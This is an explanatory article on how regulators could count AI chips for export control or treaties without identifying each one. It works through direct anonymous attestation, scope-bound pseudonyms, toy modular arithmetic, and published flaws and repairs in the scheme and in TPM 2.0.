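# Counting distinct AI chips without identifying them

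## Why is it hard to count AI chips without identifying them?

A regulator verifying compliance with rules on artificial intelligence (AI) wants to know how many genuine, rule-abiding AI chips a company or a state holds. The holder may be willing to prove the number but object to handing over a list that would let the regulator follow every chip for years. Cryptographers have a partial answer called *controlled linkability*. A chip's replies to the regulator match one another within a chosen scope, such as one regulator and one week, but nobody can match them outside that scope.

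AI accelerators are processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, much faster than general-purpose processors can. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The company or state that runs them is the *operator*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why policy focuses on this hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and move, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. High-end data-centre chips are also rare, making up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Still, a single leading developer may use more than 100,000 of them, so counting them in person is slow and checking over a network is attractive.

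### What a chip can prove from a distance

A recent data-centre accelerator contains a small security block that holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. By design, the key never leaves the chip. A matching public key lets anyone check the signatures. For each chip, the chipmaker signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model. The party that admits chips to the group of genuine ones in this way is the *issuer*, and the step in which a chip obtains its credential is *enrolment*.

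With its key and certificate the chip can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement about what it is or what it is running. Whoever receives and checks the statement is the *verifier*, here usually a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip looks up its measurements. These are short fingerprints (hashes) of its firmware and settings, which the chip recorded as it started up.
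3. The security block signs the nonce and the measurements together.
4. The chip returns the signature, the measurements and the certificate.
5. The verifier checks the issuer's signature on the certificate and the chip's signature on the reply, makes sure that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

The nonce stops an operator from replaying an old answer. If every check passes, the verifier knows that an enrolled key signed the reply after the nonce went out, and that the chip reported approved firmware. The checks don't show where the chip is or who is renting it. The technique is already common. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. It adds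 that many video games use a similar module in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

An ordinary attestation includes a certificate that identifies the chip. The certificate often carries a serial number, but removing that number would not prevent identification. Each chip has its own public key, which appears in every attestation it produces, so anyone can link two attestations from the same chip.

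### What a regulator would count for

The most immediate reason to count chips is export control. CNAS reported that in 2024 neither chip exporters nor officials at the US Department of Commerce could reliably tell who held an AI chip once it had left the country. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds the same gap from an engineering perspective, since export controls assume that somebody can verify the end user after the sale but do not provide the means to do so. A licence condition could close part of the gap by requiring the foreign buyer of 1,000 chips to show, every month or every week, that it still has 1,000 chips.

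The US Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) records that the committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed to be included in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, but at the time of the report it had neither published the final text nor voted on it.

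Reports differ on what the act would require, and the difference matters for anonymous counting. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that chipmakers would have to track the location of advanced processors. Eastland describes a choice between location tracking and "inventory monitoring". Eastland's broader reading fits the wording that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in June. The mechanisms allowed by *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) include on-site inventories, location checks that time a signal to a trusted server, and periodic attestations that all the chips "are accounted for". These attestations are certifications by a company rather than signatures from chips, though a company could support its certification with a count of chip signatures. The amendment would also let the Secretary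 of Commerce keep a record of every covered chip with its location and current end user, and a regulator with that record would not need an anonymous count. The Secretary would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and could choose different mechanisms for different regions and parties.

A second purpose is to check declared inventories under a treaty. Ansari reviews several proposals, including a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button" with chip registries, and describes all of them as conceptual or in early negotiation. A state that declared 200,000 chips would have to let others confirm the number, but it would have much stronger reasons than a commercial buyer to keep the details secret.

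The third is a cap on how many accelerators an operator may join in one high-speed cluster. O'Gara and colleagues discuss such caps, which would limit large training runs because those need many chips in close communication. A limit on computing power often amounts to a limit on chips. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number formats common in training, so the threshold was about 100,000 such chips.

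### A thousand answers

Suppose a licence requires an operator to keep 1,000 chips at an approved site. The regulator sends out 1,000 nonces and receives 1,000 valid answers. If the answers don't identify the chips that produced them, the regulator can't tell how many chips there are, because one chip could have answered several nonces.

If the answers carry serial numbers, the regulator can remove the duplicates to get its count, but it also starts to build a register of the chips. After a year of weekly checks, the register holds 52,000 entries, each with a serial number, a date and a site. Anyone who reads it can see that 200 chips moved to a second site in April, that a batch with consecutive numbers arrived in June, and that 40 chips stopped answering in September and never resumed.

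Chips could also sign their answers without any identifier. Cryptographers can build signatures that prove only that an enrolled chip made the answer, so two answers from one chip look no more alike than two from different chips. This fully protects the operator's privacy but makes the count worthless, because 1,000 answers could come from 1,000 chips, from 600, or from a single chip that answered 1,000 times.

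In a *Sybil attack*, one participant poses as many. This threatens every system that counts identities that are easy to create. The usual defence is to tie each identity to something scarce, such as a passport or a payment card. For chips, this is a key that the issuer has certified. But a certified key protects the count only if the verifier can notice when the same key signs twice, and fully anonymous signatures prevent this. The verifier can confirm that every answer is genuine but can't tell whether any two came from different chips.

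Even if the regulator demands all the answers at once, a single chip may have time to produce many of them. If a signature takes *t* seconds and the deadline is *d* seconds, one chip can produce *d/t* answers in time, so *n* answers prove only that at least *n·t/d* chips are present. With a signing time of five milliseconds and a deadline of one second (both illustrative), 1,000 answers prove only that there are at least five chips. A shorter deadline would raise this minimum, but honest chips that are busy or have a slow connection would start to miss the deadline.

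Another simple idea is to disguise the serial number by having each chip send a hash of it and the week's date, which would stay the same all week and then change. This would hide the chip's identity from a stranger, but not from a regulator or chipmaker with a list of the serial numbers, because a computer can hash several million numbers in seconds and look up every match. The changing value therefore has to depend on a secret that stays in the chip.

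Putting the same private key in all of a chipmaker's chips does not solve the problem either. The signatures would not identify individual chips, but they would not reveal repeats either, so they would not improve the count. An attacker who extracted the key from one chip could imitate any number of chips in software, with no accelerator present. The issuer could not revoke the stolen key without cutting off every legitimate chip that uses it. Extraction is a realistic worry because the operator has the hardware in its own building, and CNAS warns that commercial security mechanisms of this kind do not usually aim to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. If each chip had a separate key, a theft would compromise only that chip's identity.

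The remaining option is a trusted go-between who sees the serial numbers and passes on only the total. Current practice is closest to this option. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of hardware during US government inspections. This approach still counts chips by identifying them. A go-between of this sort could spare the operator from showing the register to the government, but the company that sold the chips would still hold it.

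With controlled linkability, each chip's answer includes a *pseudonym*, which the chip computes from its secret key and the *scope*, a public string that might name the regulator and the week. A chip's pseudonym stays the same within a scope and has no recognisable relation to its pseudonym in any other. In the example, the regulator would see 1,000 different pseudonyms in one week and 1,000 new ones in the next. If a single chip answered 1,000 times in one week, all its answers would show the same pseudonym and the regulator would count one chip. If 50 chips went missing, the regulator would count 950 but would not know which ones were missing. The period for which a scope is valid, here a week, is called the *epoch*.

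### Inflating and hiding

A count can go wrong in two directions, and operators in different positions want different errors.

An operator with an export licence has to show that it holds many chips, so it gains by inflating the count. If it has secretly sold 300 of its 1,000 chips, for example, it needs the remaining 700 to look like 1,000. When each chip uses the same pseudonym every time it signs within a scope, the 700 chips will yield only 700 pseudonyms, however many times they sign.

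An operator under a cap has a reason to undercount its chips. If the limit is 1,000 and it owns 1,300, it can keep 300 off the network or in an undeclared building and let the rest respond correctly. Every signature will be valid, every pseudonym will be distinct, and the total will be 1,000, which is within the limit. No signature scheme can detect the missing chips, because a chip that never responds produces no signature to check, so the count is only a lower bound on the number of chips the operator has.

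Evidence of hidden chips has to come from elsewhere. Ansari discusses metering a building's electricity and using infrared imaging, which can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Both methods are coarse. Power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often such methods raise false alarms.

Sales and production records are a better way to detect hidden chips, since few firms design and make AI chips. If a treaty body knew how many chips the factories had made, it could require that the operators' counts, plus documented scrap, add up to that total. An operator who hid 300 chips would then leave a shortfall of 300, which someone would have to cover by inflating a count with false answers. Linkable answers can catch that inflation. This method depends on honest production figures and on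 the participation of every holder, and an export regime that covers only some countries cannot secure full participation.

A smuggling case that CNAS describes shows how much the timing of a count matters. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An exact count on the day of the inspection would have come to 2,400, with or without serial numbers. A second count soon afterwards would have exposed the scheme, even if the regulator could not tell one chip from another.

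### Whose privacy, and against whom

Much of the early work on anonymous attestation concerned personal computers, where anyone who can use a key to track a laptop can also track its owner. An accelerator in a data centre is not tied to an individual in this way. The privacy at stake is the operator's, and it is closer to trade secrecy or, where the operator is a state, to military secrecy.

A register of serial numbers would reveal the size and growth of an operator's fleet, which indicate how large a model the operator could train. It would also show where the chips are and any transfers between sites, which interests competitors and anyone planning sabotage. Batches of new serial numbers would reveal purchases. The register might even reveal workloads, if thousands of chips regularly change their settings together or stop answering at the same hours. Controlled linkability hides only some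 of this. The verifier still learns how many chips answer in each scope, because it needs that number for the count, and a series of weekly totals reveals growth, but it does not learn which of this week's chips it saw last week.

The operator wants protection first from the verifier, especially when the verifier is a foreign government. It also wants protection from the issuer, which usually makes the chips, sells them to the operator's rivals too, and took part in enrolment. If the issuer kept copies of the secret keys, it could compute every pseudonym and undo the anonymity. The operator also wants protection from other verifiers, who may pool the data they have collected, and from anyone who breaks into a verifier's database.

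Governments have given operators some reason to be suspicious. CNAS cites the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which its makers presented as a security device but which contained a back door to users' private data. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed mechanisms in AI hardware could also extend state surveillance, and that companies will worry about their trade secrets.

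There is still a serious case for identifying chips. When a smuggled chip turns up in a prohibited country, investigators can use its serial number to trace it to the buyer who let it go. One stated aim of the later improvements in Huizenga is to "identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries", and anonymous totals do little to help with that. An exporting state that sold the chips and holds the invoices can reasonably ask for the register. The argument is much weaker between rival states under a treaty, where neither side will let the other track its hardware and the alternative to an anonymous count may be no count. Arms-control negotiators faced a similar conflict over missiles and warheads.

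### Four properties

A scheme needs four properties to produce a count that is both trustworthy and anonymous. These properties concern keys, and whether each key corresponds to a single physical chip is a separate question.

*Validity* means that only an enrolled chip reporting approved firmware can produce an answer that passes the check. Without validity, an operator could generate the answers on an ordinary server.

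The second property is *one count per chip per scope*. All of a chip's answers within a scope show the same pseudonym, so *k* chips can never yield more than *k* pseudonyms in that scope. This defends against the Sybil attack. Each answer must include a proof that the chip computed the pseudonym from its enrolled key. Otherwise, the operator could choose pseudonyms freely and make one chip count as a thousand.

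*Unlinkability across scopes* protects the operator. A verifier who has one answer from this week and one from last week should do no better than guessing when trying to tell whether the same chip made both. In stronger versions of the property, this holds even if the issuer helps the verifier.

The last is *non-frameability*, which means that nobody, not even the issuer, can make a valid answer that matches an honest chip's pseudonym. A forged match adds nothing to the count, but a regulator may well treat repeated answers as a sign of cheating. A hostile issuer or rival operator that could forge matches could therefore make an honest fleet look fraudulent. The honest operator could not easily clear itself, because it might have to reveal which of its chips gave the first answer to show that the second came from elsewhere.

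## How does a basename make one chip's answers match?

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) is a signature scheme that lets a chip prove it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, designed it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in ordinary computers. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, adopted it. Unlike an ordinary group signature, DAA has no manager who can later reveal who signed, but the signer and the verifier can agree that certain signatures will match. They do this with a *basename*, the attestation literature's word for a scope string.

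Before DAA, the Trusted Computing Group relied on a go-between that knew every TPM's built-in key and certified a new key whenever a TPM needed to prove it was genuine. Camenisch (2007) explains in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that the go-between had to take part in every transaction, and that a verifier who colluded with it or obtained its records could identify each TPM. DAA needs the issuer only when a chip enrols.

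In an AI accelerator, the security block would do what the TPM does. The server containing the accelerator is the *host*, which relays the chip's messages and does some of the computing for it. The operator controls the host but should not be able to read the chip's secrets.

### A pseudonym as a power of the base

DAA does its arithmetic in a *group*, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third and a way to undo every combination. A small example is the numbers from 1 to 22, where combining two numbers means multiplying them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 4 are then 4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13, 6 and 1, after which the sequence repeats. These eleven numbers form a smaller group inside the larger one, a *subgroup* of order 11.

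At enrolment, each chip picks a secret number *f*, here between 1 and 10. To answer under a basename, it also needs a base *B* from the subgroup. The host computes *B* by hashing the basename to a number and raising that number to the power 22/11 = 2, which always gives a member of the subgroup. If "Regulator A, week 1" hashes to 2 and "Regulator A, week 2" hashes to 3, the bases are 4 and 9. The chip's pseudonym under each basename is *N = B^f*.

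| Chip | Secret *f* | Pseudonym in week 1 (base 4) | Pseudonym in week 2 (base 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Second chip | 7 | 8 | 4 |

The first entry, for example, is 4^3 = 64, which leaves 18 after subtracting 46. If the two chips send the regulator a thousand valid signatures in week 1, each signature contains either 18 or 8, so the regulator counts two chips. In week 2 the values are 16 and 4, and the count is still two.

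A group this small gives no security. Finding *f* from *B* and *N* is the *discrete logarithm* problem, and here anyone can solve it by listing the powers of 4. The third is 18, so *f* is 3. There are also only ten possible secrets, so if there were eleven chips, at least two would share a secret and be counted as one. Camenisch gives 1,632 bits as a reasonable size for the modulus and 208 bits for the order of the subgroup. That allows about 4 × 10^62 possible secrets, too many to list, and the chance that any two of 100,000 chips pick the same one is about 1 in 10^53.

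### Proving knowledge of the secret

The chip has to prove that *N* contains a secret the issuer has signed, to keep the operator from inventing pseudonyms. It does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the verifier that the prover knows a secret satisfying some equation but reveals nothing else about the secret.

DAA builds its proofs from Schnorr's identification protocol. With the first chip's numbers (*B* = 4, *f* = 3, *N* = 18), one run could go like this:

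1. The chip picks a random number *r* = 5 and sends *t* = 4^5, which leaves 12.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, *c* = 2.
3. The chip returns *s = r − c·f* = 5 − 6 = −1. Exponents of 4 repeat every 11 steps, so this is the same as 10.
4. The verifier checks that *B^s · N^c = t*. Here 4^10 leaves 6, 18^2 leaves 2, and their product is 12, as it should be.

A prover who could answer two different challenges for the same *t* would have to know *f*. If the challenge had been 4, the correct answer would have been 5 − 12 = −7, or 4. From the answers 10 and 4, anyone can compute (10 − 4)/(4 − 2) = 3, which is the secret *f*. A prover who does not know *f* can therefore prepare for only one challenge, and the chance that a challenge of *k* random bits matches it is 1 in 2^*k*.

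The verifier still learns nothing about *f* from the exchange, because anyone could produce a record that looks just as valid by picking *s* and *c* first and then calculating the *t* that fits them. The chip must pick a new *r* each time, since two answers with the same *r* would reveal *f* in the way just described.

The chip and host turn the exchange into a signature by replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash of *t*, the public values and the message. They can't choose the hash's value, so it works as well as a random challenge. In attestation, the hashed data include the verifier's nonce and the chip's measurements.

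The protocol extends to several equations at once. To show that the same secret appears in two of them, the chip uses the same *r* and the same answer *s* for both. DAA relies on this to tie the pseudonym to the chip's credential.

### How the issuer signs a secret it cannot see

The issuer publishes a large number *n*, the product of two primes that only it knows, together with three other numbers, *Z*, *R* and *S*. A credential for the secret *f* consists of three numbers *A*, *e* and *v* that satisfy

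*Z = A^e · R^f · S^v* (mod *n*).

To produce *A*, the issuer has to take an *e*-th root modulo *n*. It can do this because it knows the primes, and without them nobody has a practical method. In slightly simplified form, enrolment runs as follows:

1. The chip picks *f* and another random number *v₁*, and sends *U = R^f · S^v₁*. The random factor hides *f* from the issuer.
2. It also sends *N_I*, a pseudonym computed from *f* and a base that belongs to the issuer, and proves in zero knowledge that *U* and *N_I* contain the same *f*.
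3. The issuer encrypts a random number with the chip's built-in public key. The chip decrypts it and returns a hash of that number and *U*, which shows that *U* came from a genuine chip.
4. The issuer compares *N_I* with its list of stolen keys and with this chip's earlier enrolments, and decides whether to go ahead.
5. The issuer picks a prime *e* and a random *v₂*, and computes *A* as the *e*-th root of *Z/(U · S^v₂)*. It returns all three numbers and proves that it computed *A* correctly.
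6. The chip sets *v = v₁ + v₂* and keeps *f* and *v*. The host stores *A* and *e*.

The issuer knows which chip it is enrolling because it has checked the built-in key. But it doesn't know *f*, so it can't compute the pseudonyms the chip will use later. The proof in step 5 protects the operator from an issuer that tries to recognise a chip later by giving it a malformed *A*.

Camenisch mentions a limit that would matter for a large fleet. The security argument for the issuer holds only if the issuer enrols chips in small batches, perhaps 20 to 30 at a time, and finishes each batch before starting the next. At 25 chips to a batch, a fleet of 100,000 would need 4,000 batches. There are ways around the limit, but they needed too much extra code in the TPM.

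### How the chip signs under a basename

To sign, the chip has to use its credential without showing it, because *A* would identify the chip as surely as a serial number would. The host solves this with a disguise. It picks a random *w* and replaces *A* with *A′ = A · S^(−w)*. If *v* also becomes *v + e·w*, the extra factors cancel and the credential equation still holds, but *A′* looks like a new random number each time. The complete exchange is:

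1. The verifier sends a nonce and a basename.
2. The host hashes the basename to a base *B* and passes it to the chip, which checks that *B* is in the right subgroup.
3. The chip computes *N = B^f*.
4. The host disguises the credential.
5. The chip and the host together prove that they know values of *f*, *e* and *v* that satisfy the credential equation, and that the same *f* satisfies *N = B^f*.
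6. The verifier checks the proof, hashes the basename itself to make sure that *B* is correct, and compares *N* with the pseudonyms that known stolen keys would produce.

The chip checks the base in step 2 because a bad base can leak information about the chip's secret, *f*. In the toy group, 22 lies outside the subgroup. If a chip accepted 22 as a base, the pseudonym would be 22 for an odd *f* and 1 for an even *f*, which would reveal whether *f* is odd or even.

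To count chips, the regulator discards the signatures that fail a check and counts the different values of *N* among the rest.

The division of work suits a data centre. The regulator doesn't have to trust the operator's server, which can't finish a proof without *f*. The operator has to trust its own server to preserve anonymity, because a corrupted server could always attach a label to the chip's messages. Camenisch notes that anonymity returns once the owner removes the corrupted software.

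### Why each property holds

Within the subgroup, raising any base other than 1 to different secrets gives different results, and raising it to the same secret always gives the same result. A chip with one certified *f* therefore has only one valid pseudonym under a basename. To get a second, the operator would have to forge a credential for another *f*. The *strong RSA assumption* rules this out. Under this assumption, nobody given *n* and a random number *u* can find an exponent *e* greater than 1 and an *e*-th root of *u*. The argument also treats the hash function as truly random, a common idealisation called the random oracle model.

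A host can also get a second pseudonym for its chip by requesting one from the issuer. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, explain that a TPM derives its secret *f* from an internal seed, the issuer's long-term key and a counter that the host selects. If the host changes the counter, the chip produces a new secret. Camenisch lets the issuer decide how many secrets to certify for one TPM. To count chips, the issuer must certify only one secret per chip, and it can enforce this limit because it sees the chip's built-in key at every enrolment.

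The count is therefore reliable only if the issuer is honest. Smyth and colleagues point out that a dishonest issuer could supply a new credential for every signature, and then no two signatures would match. If a state's own chipmaker were the issuer under a treaty, the state could inflate its total this way without breaking any cryptography.

An issuer may also run several groups, for example one for each generation of chips. The original scheme derives *f* from the issuer's long-term key rather than a particular group's key, so a chip that joins two groups can still show the same pseudonym in both. Smyth and colleagues describe preventing this by adding the group's public key to the hash that produces the base. This improves privacy, but a regulator who accepted signatures from both groups would count the chip twice.

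Pseudonyms from different scopes are unlinkable only if nobody knows which power of one base gives the other. In the toy group, 9 equals 4^8, so an observer who knows this can raise each week 1 pseudonym to the eighth power to get the same chip's week 2 pseudonym. This turns 18 into 16 and 8 into 4. In a group of realistic size, a regulator who could choose the bases directly could do the same by making one base a known power of another. Hashing the basename prevents this because nobody can steer the hash towards a base with a known relation to an earlier one.

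To tell whether pseudonyms from two successive weeks belong to the same chip, an observer who doesn't know how the weeks' bases are related has to solve the *decisional Diffie-Hellman* problem. This means determining, from *B*, *B^a*, *B^b* and a fourth element, whether the fourth is *B^(ab)* or random. Here *B* is this week's base, *a* is the chip's secret *f*, and *b* is the unknown exponent that turns this week's base into next week's. *B^a* is then the chip's pseudonym this week, and the fourth element is a pseudonym from next week, which equals *B^(ab)* if it belongs to the same chip. Cryptographers assume that in suitable groups no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing.

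The other parts of the signature don't help the observer link two signatures. Camenisch argues that one could replace first the numbers in the proof, then the disguised *A′*, and finally *B* and *N* with random numbers, and that nobody could notice any of these changes without solving the Diffie-Hellman problem. Since two sets of random numbers can't be linked, neither can the two signatures. The same reasoning applies to the issuer, whose record *N_I* from enrolment is another base raised to the power *f*.

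This reasoning fails if the issuer and the verifier use the same basename, which Smyth and colleagues found the 2004 scheme allowed. The chip's value at enrolment was then identical to its later pseudonym. The issuer knew which chip had enrolled, so it could identify the chip from its signature. Someone who watched both exchanges could also identify the chip if its built-in key was visible during enrolment.

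This could happen with AI chips, because a chipmaker might both enrol its products and count them. The repair hashes the digit 1 with a verifier's basename and the digit 0 with an issuer's, so the two bases differ even when the basenames are the same. Only the host's software has to change. ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, found the flaw in 39 seconds and confirmed in 26 seconds that the repaired version satisfied the privacy definition. The confirmation applies to a simplified model that assumes perfect cryptographic building blocks, so it does not rule out attacks on the underlying mathematics.

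Smyth and colleagues also point out that a signer can't realistically remember every basename it has used, and might make signatures linkable by accident. They recommend building basenames from information the signer can check, such as the verifier's public key, the terms of the service, and start and expiry dates. The basename then shows which verifiers share a scope and how long that scope lasts.

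Non-frameability depends on the proof of knowledge. Suppose a rival has seen an honest chip's pseudonym 18 and wants to send the regulator another signature with the same pseudonym. Copying the old signature fails because it contains an old nonce. A new signature needs a new proof that the sender knows the *f* in 18 = 4^*f*. If the rival could produce such proofs, someone could run the rival's method twice with different challenges and extract *f* from the answers, as in the Schnorr example, which would solve a discrete logarithm. A dishonest issuer can invent chips by certifying secrets of its own, but for the same reason it can't imitate a chip whose secret it never learned.

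### Why a counting verifier must refuse random bases

DAA can also run without a basename, in which case the host picks a random base for each signature and sends it with the pseudonym. The proof works as before, and the verifier can still recognise a stolen key by raising the random base to each secret on its list. But signatures from one chip no longer match, so the verifier can't use them to count distinct chips.

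In the toy group, the chip with *f* = 3 could use the bases 4, 9 and 2 in turn, giving the pseudonyms 18, 16 and 8, so that it looked like three chips. The other chip, with *f* = 7, also gives the pseudonym 8 under base 4. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the chips from whether pseudonyms from different bases match.

Brickell and colleagues let the user choose between linkable and unlinkable signatures, in agreement with the recipient. A regulator who wants a count must instead accept only signatures made with a named base, and must check that the base in each signature is the hash of the right basename. If the verifier skipped that check, an operator could sign under as many different bases as it liked, and one chip could again pass for a thousand.

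Random bases can still be useful after the count. Camenisch describes a two-step method. A platform first signs under a long-lasting base and, if its pseudonym hasn't appeared too often, receives a single-use anonymous credential tied to the same TPM. It then uses the credential in a separate transaction with a random base. A regulator could adapt this by giving each pseudonym one such credential a week and asking for detailed firmware reports in the second step. The regulator would receive at most one report per credential but could not tell which pseudonym a report belonged to.

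### How cryptographers repaired the definitions

DAA spread much faster than confidence in its proofs grew. Smyth and colleagues cite an estimate that over 500 million computers contained a TPM of the generation that supported the 2004 scheme, and a claim that owners had turned on only 5% of those TPMs. Everyday use therefore tested the scheme less than one would expect from the number of TPMs installed.

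A security proof shows only that a scheme meets a particular definition, and the early definitions had gaps. The 2004 definition treated signing and checking as a single event, so it did not cover a verifier who stores signatures, compares them later or shows them to someone else. A regulator would want to do all of these. The definition also had no explicit rule about when signatures should match.

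*Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation and a Concrete Scheme* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) instead defined security through games between an attacker and a challenger. In the privacy game, the attacker had to tell which of two signers had made a signature, and a scheme passed if no attacker could do noticeably better than guessing. However, useless schemes could pass the forgery game. One example is a scheme whose "signature" is just a hash of the chip's secret, whatever the message. Anyone who had seen one such signature could attach it to any other message, but the game did not count a reused signature as a forgery. The definition also lacked a game for non-frameability, so a scheme could pass even if its linking test matched every pair of signatures and therefore counted any fleet as a single chip. Smyth and colleagues stress that these criticisms concern the accountability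 half of the definition and do not affect its privacy half.

A later set of games closed most of the gaps but treated the chip and the host as one party, either both honest or both corrupt. They therefore did not cover the case a regulator worries about most, an honest chip in a dishonest operator's server.

In 2016 cryptographers proposed a definition that treats the two separately. It uses the universal composability framework, which starts from an imaginary trusted party that enrols chips, records every signature and always correctly reports which ones match. A real protocol is secure if no observer can distinguish it from this ideal, even when other protocols run alongside it. One of the requirements is close to what a count needs. If the issuer is honest, an attacker who controls *n* corrupted chips can produce at most *n* signatures under one basename that do not match each other. Non-frameability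 must also hold, even if the issuer is corrupt.

No existing DAA scheme met the new definition. Cryptographers had to modify a scheme supported by TPM 2.0, the next generation of the chip, before they could prove it secure. Another scheme had become an international standard even though anyone could forge its attestations with a credential made of four ones. Every power of 1 is 1, so this credential satisfied the equations for any secret. An operator could have used it to create as many pseudonyms as it wanted without owning a chip.

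### The flaws in the TPM 2.0 commands

TPM 2.0 moved DAA to elliptic curves, so the group elements are points on a curve, but the equation *N = B^f* still holds. It also reduced the TPM's role to a few general commands that a host can use to build several DAA schemes. To make a signature, the host first calls a Commit command with a basename and an element *g* of its choice. The TPM picks a random *r* and returns *g^r* and the pseudonym. The TPM then hashes the message to get *c* and returns *s = r + c·f* in response to a Sign command.

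*One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets out to repair two known flaws in this design. One comes from the host's freedom to choose *g*. Since *g^s = g^r · (g^f)^c*, the host can divide *g^s* by *g^r* and take the *c*-th root to obtain *g^f*. It can then submit *g^f* as the next element to get *g^(f²)*, and so on. A long series of such powers makes *f* much easier to find. On a 256-bit curve of a type common in these schemes, security falls from 128 bits to 85. This cuts an attacker's work by a factor of about nine trillion, although 2^85 steps is still an enormous computation.

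The same weakness lets someone who takes over a server check whether its chip made an earlier anonymous signature, by feeding the chip the base from that signature and seeing whether the result matches. Camenisch and colleagues stopped this by having the TPM derive its elements from a hash or use one fixed element, so the host can no longer submit an arbitrary *g*. They also designed replacements for existing DAA schemes that did not work under this restriction.

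Even the revised command computes the pseudonym for any basename the host supplies. An inspector with last year's records and access to a server could have the server's chip compute last year's pseudonyms, then look them up in those records. To prevent this, the chip would have to reject expired basenames, which requires a trusted clock.

The other flaw was in the published proof that a host can't sign a message without the TPM's approval. The proof used a simulated TPM with no key, which had to guess which of the host's *n* hashed messages the host would sign. It guessed correctly only one time in *n*, so the proof failed. This left the guarantee unproven, but it didn't show that a host could forge a signature. An earlier proposal repaired the proof by having the TPM add a random number it chose to the final hash, but that number became part of the signature, and a dishonest TPM could hide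 a message in it.

### Chips that might betray their operator

Such a hidden message could be the chip's serial number. All earlier DAA protocols relied on an honest TPM for anonymity, but an owner can't check from outside whether the TPM is honest, because an encrypted serial number looks like a random number. The danger is greater for AI chips if the company that makes them is also the issuer and the operator trusts neither the company nor its government.

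Camenisch and colleagues let the host take part in every random choice. The TPM first commits to its random number by sending a hash of it. The host reveals its own number only after that, and the signature uses a combination of the two. The TPM can't adjust its choice afterwards, so the result is random as long as the host is honest. The host also adds randomness to *r*. They proved that, with these changes, the TPM's contribution reveals nothing extra even if the TPM is corrupt. The TPM can still refuse to sign, but it can't mark the signatures it produces.

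The changes altered existing commands and added no new ones. By 2017 the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of the changes for the next revision of TPM 2.0 and was reviewing the rest. Cryptographers have also designed a protocol that divides the signing itself between chip and host and moves the proof about the credential to the host. It protects privacy better if the chip is corrupt, but would need larger changes to the TPM.

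The revised design also lets the host server hold part of the secret, so that *f* is the sum of the chip's share and the server's share. This helps the operator's privacy, but if the operator could change its share freely, one chip would have a new pseudonym each time and could be counted more than once. The credential prevents this because it covers the combined secret, so a different share needs a new credential. The issuer can refuse to give one to a chip that already has one.

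## Can different verifiers compare notes?

An operator may have to answer to several verifiers, such as a treaty body and the regulator of the state that exported its chips. If the chips gave both the same pseudonyms, the two could merge their records and learn more than either knew alone. *Per-verifier pseudonyms* prevent this by making the verifier's identity part of the scope. A verifier can still link the responses it receives from the same chip, but nobody can link them to that chip's responses to another verifier.

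### From Chaum to the German identity card

The idea is older than attestation. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) traces it to a 1985 article by the cryptographer David Chaum, which discussed unlinkable pseudonyms, a limit of one pseudonym per organisation, and ways to hold their owners accountable. In 2000, Anna Lysyanskaya and her co-authors added protection against dishonest users and built pseudonyms from discrete logarithms, much as DAA does.

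The ABC4Trust project later distinguished three kinds of pseudonym. A *verifiable* pseudonym comes from a secret key. A *certified* pseudonym comes from a key for which the holder has a credential. A *scope-exclusive* pseudonym is the only one that a key can produce for a given scope string. Counting chips requires pseudonyms that are both certified and scope-exclusive. Certification shows that the pseudonym comes from an enrolled chip, and exclusivity prevents that chip from producing a second one for the same scope.

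The German national identity card has a pseudonym function of this type. *Pseudonym*, a page on the card's information site Personalausweisportal, explains that the chip combines its private key with a public key from the service provider's authorisation certificate. The provider recognises the account at the next login but receives no name or address.

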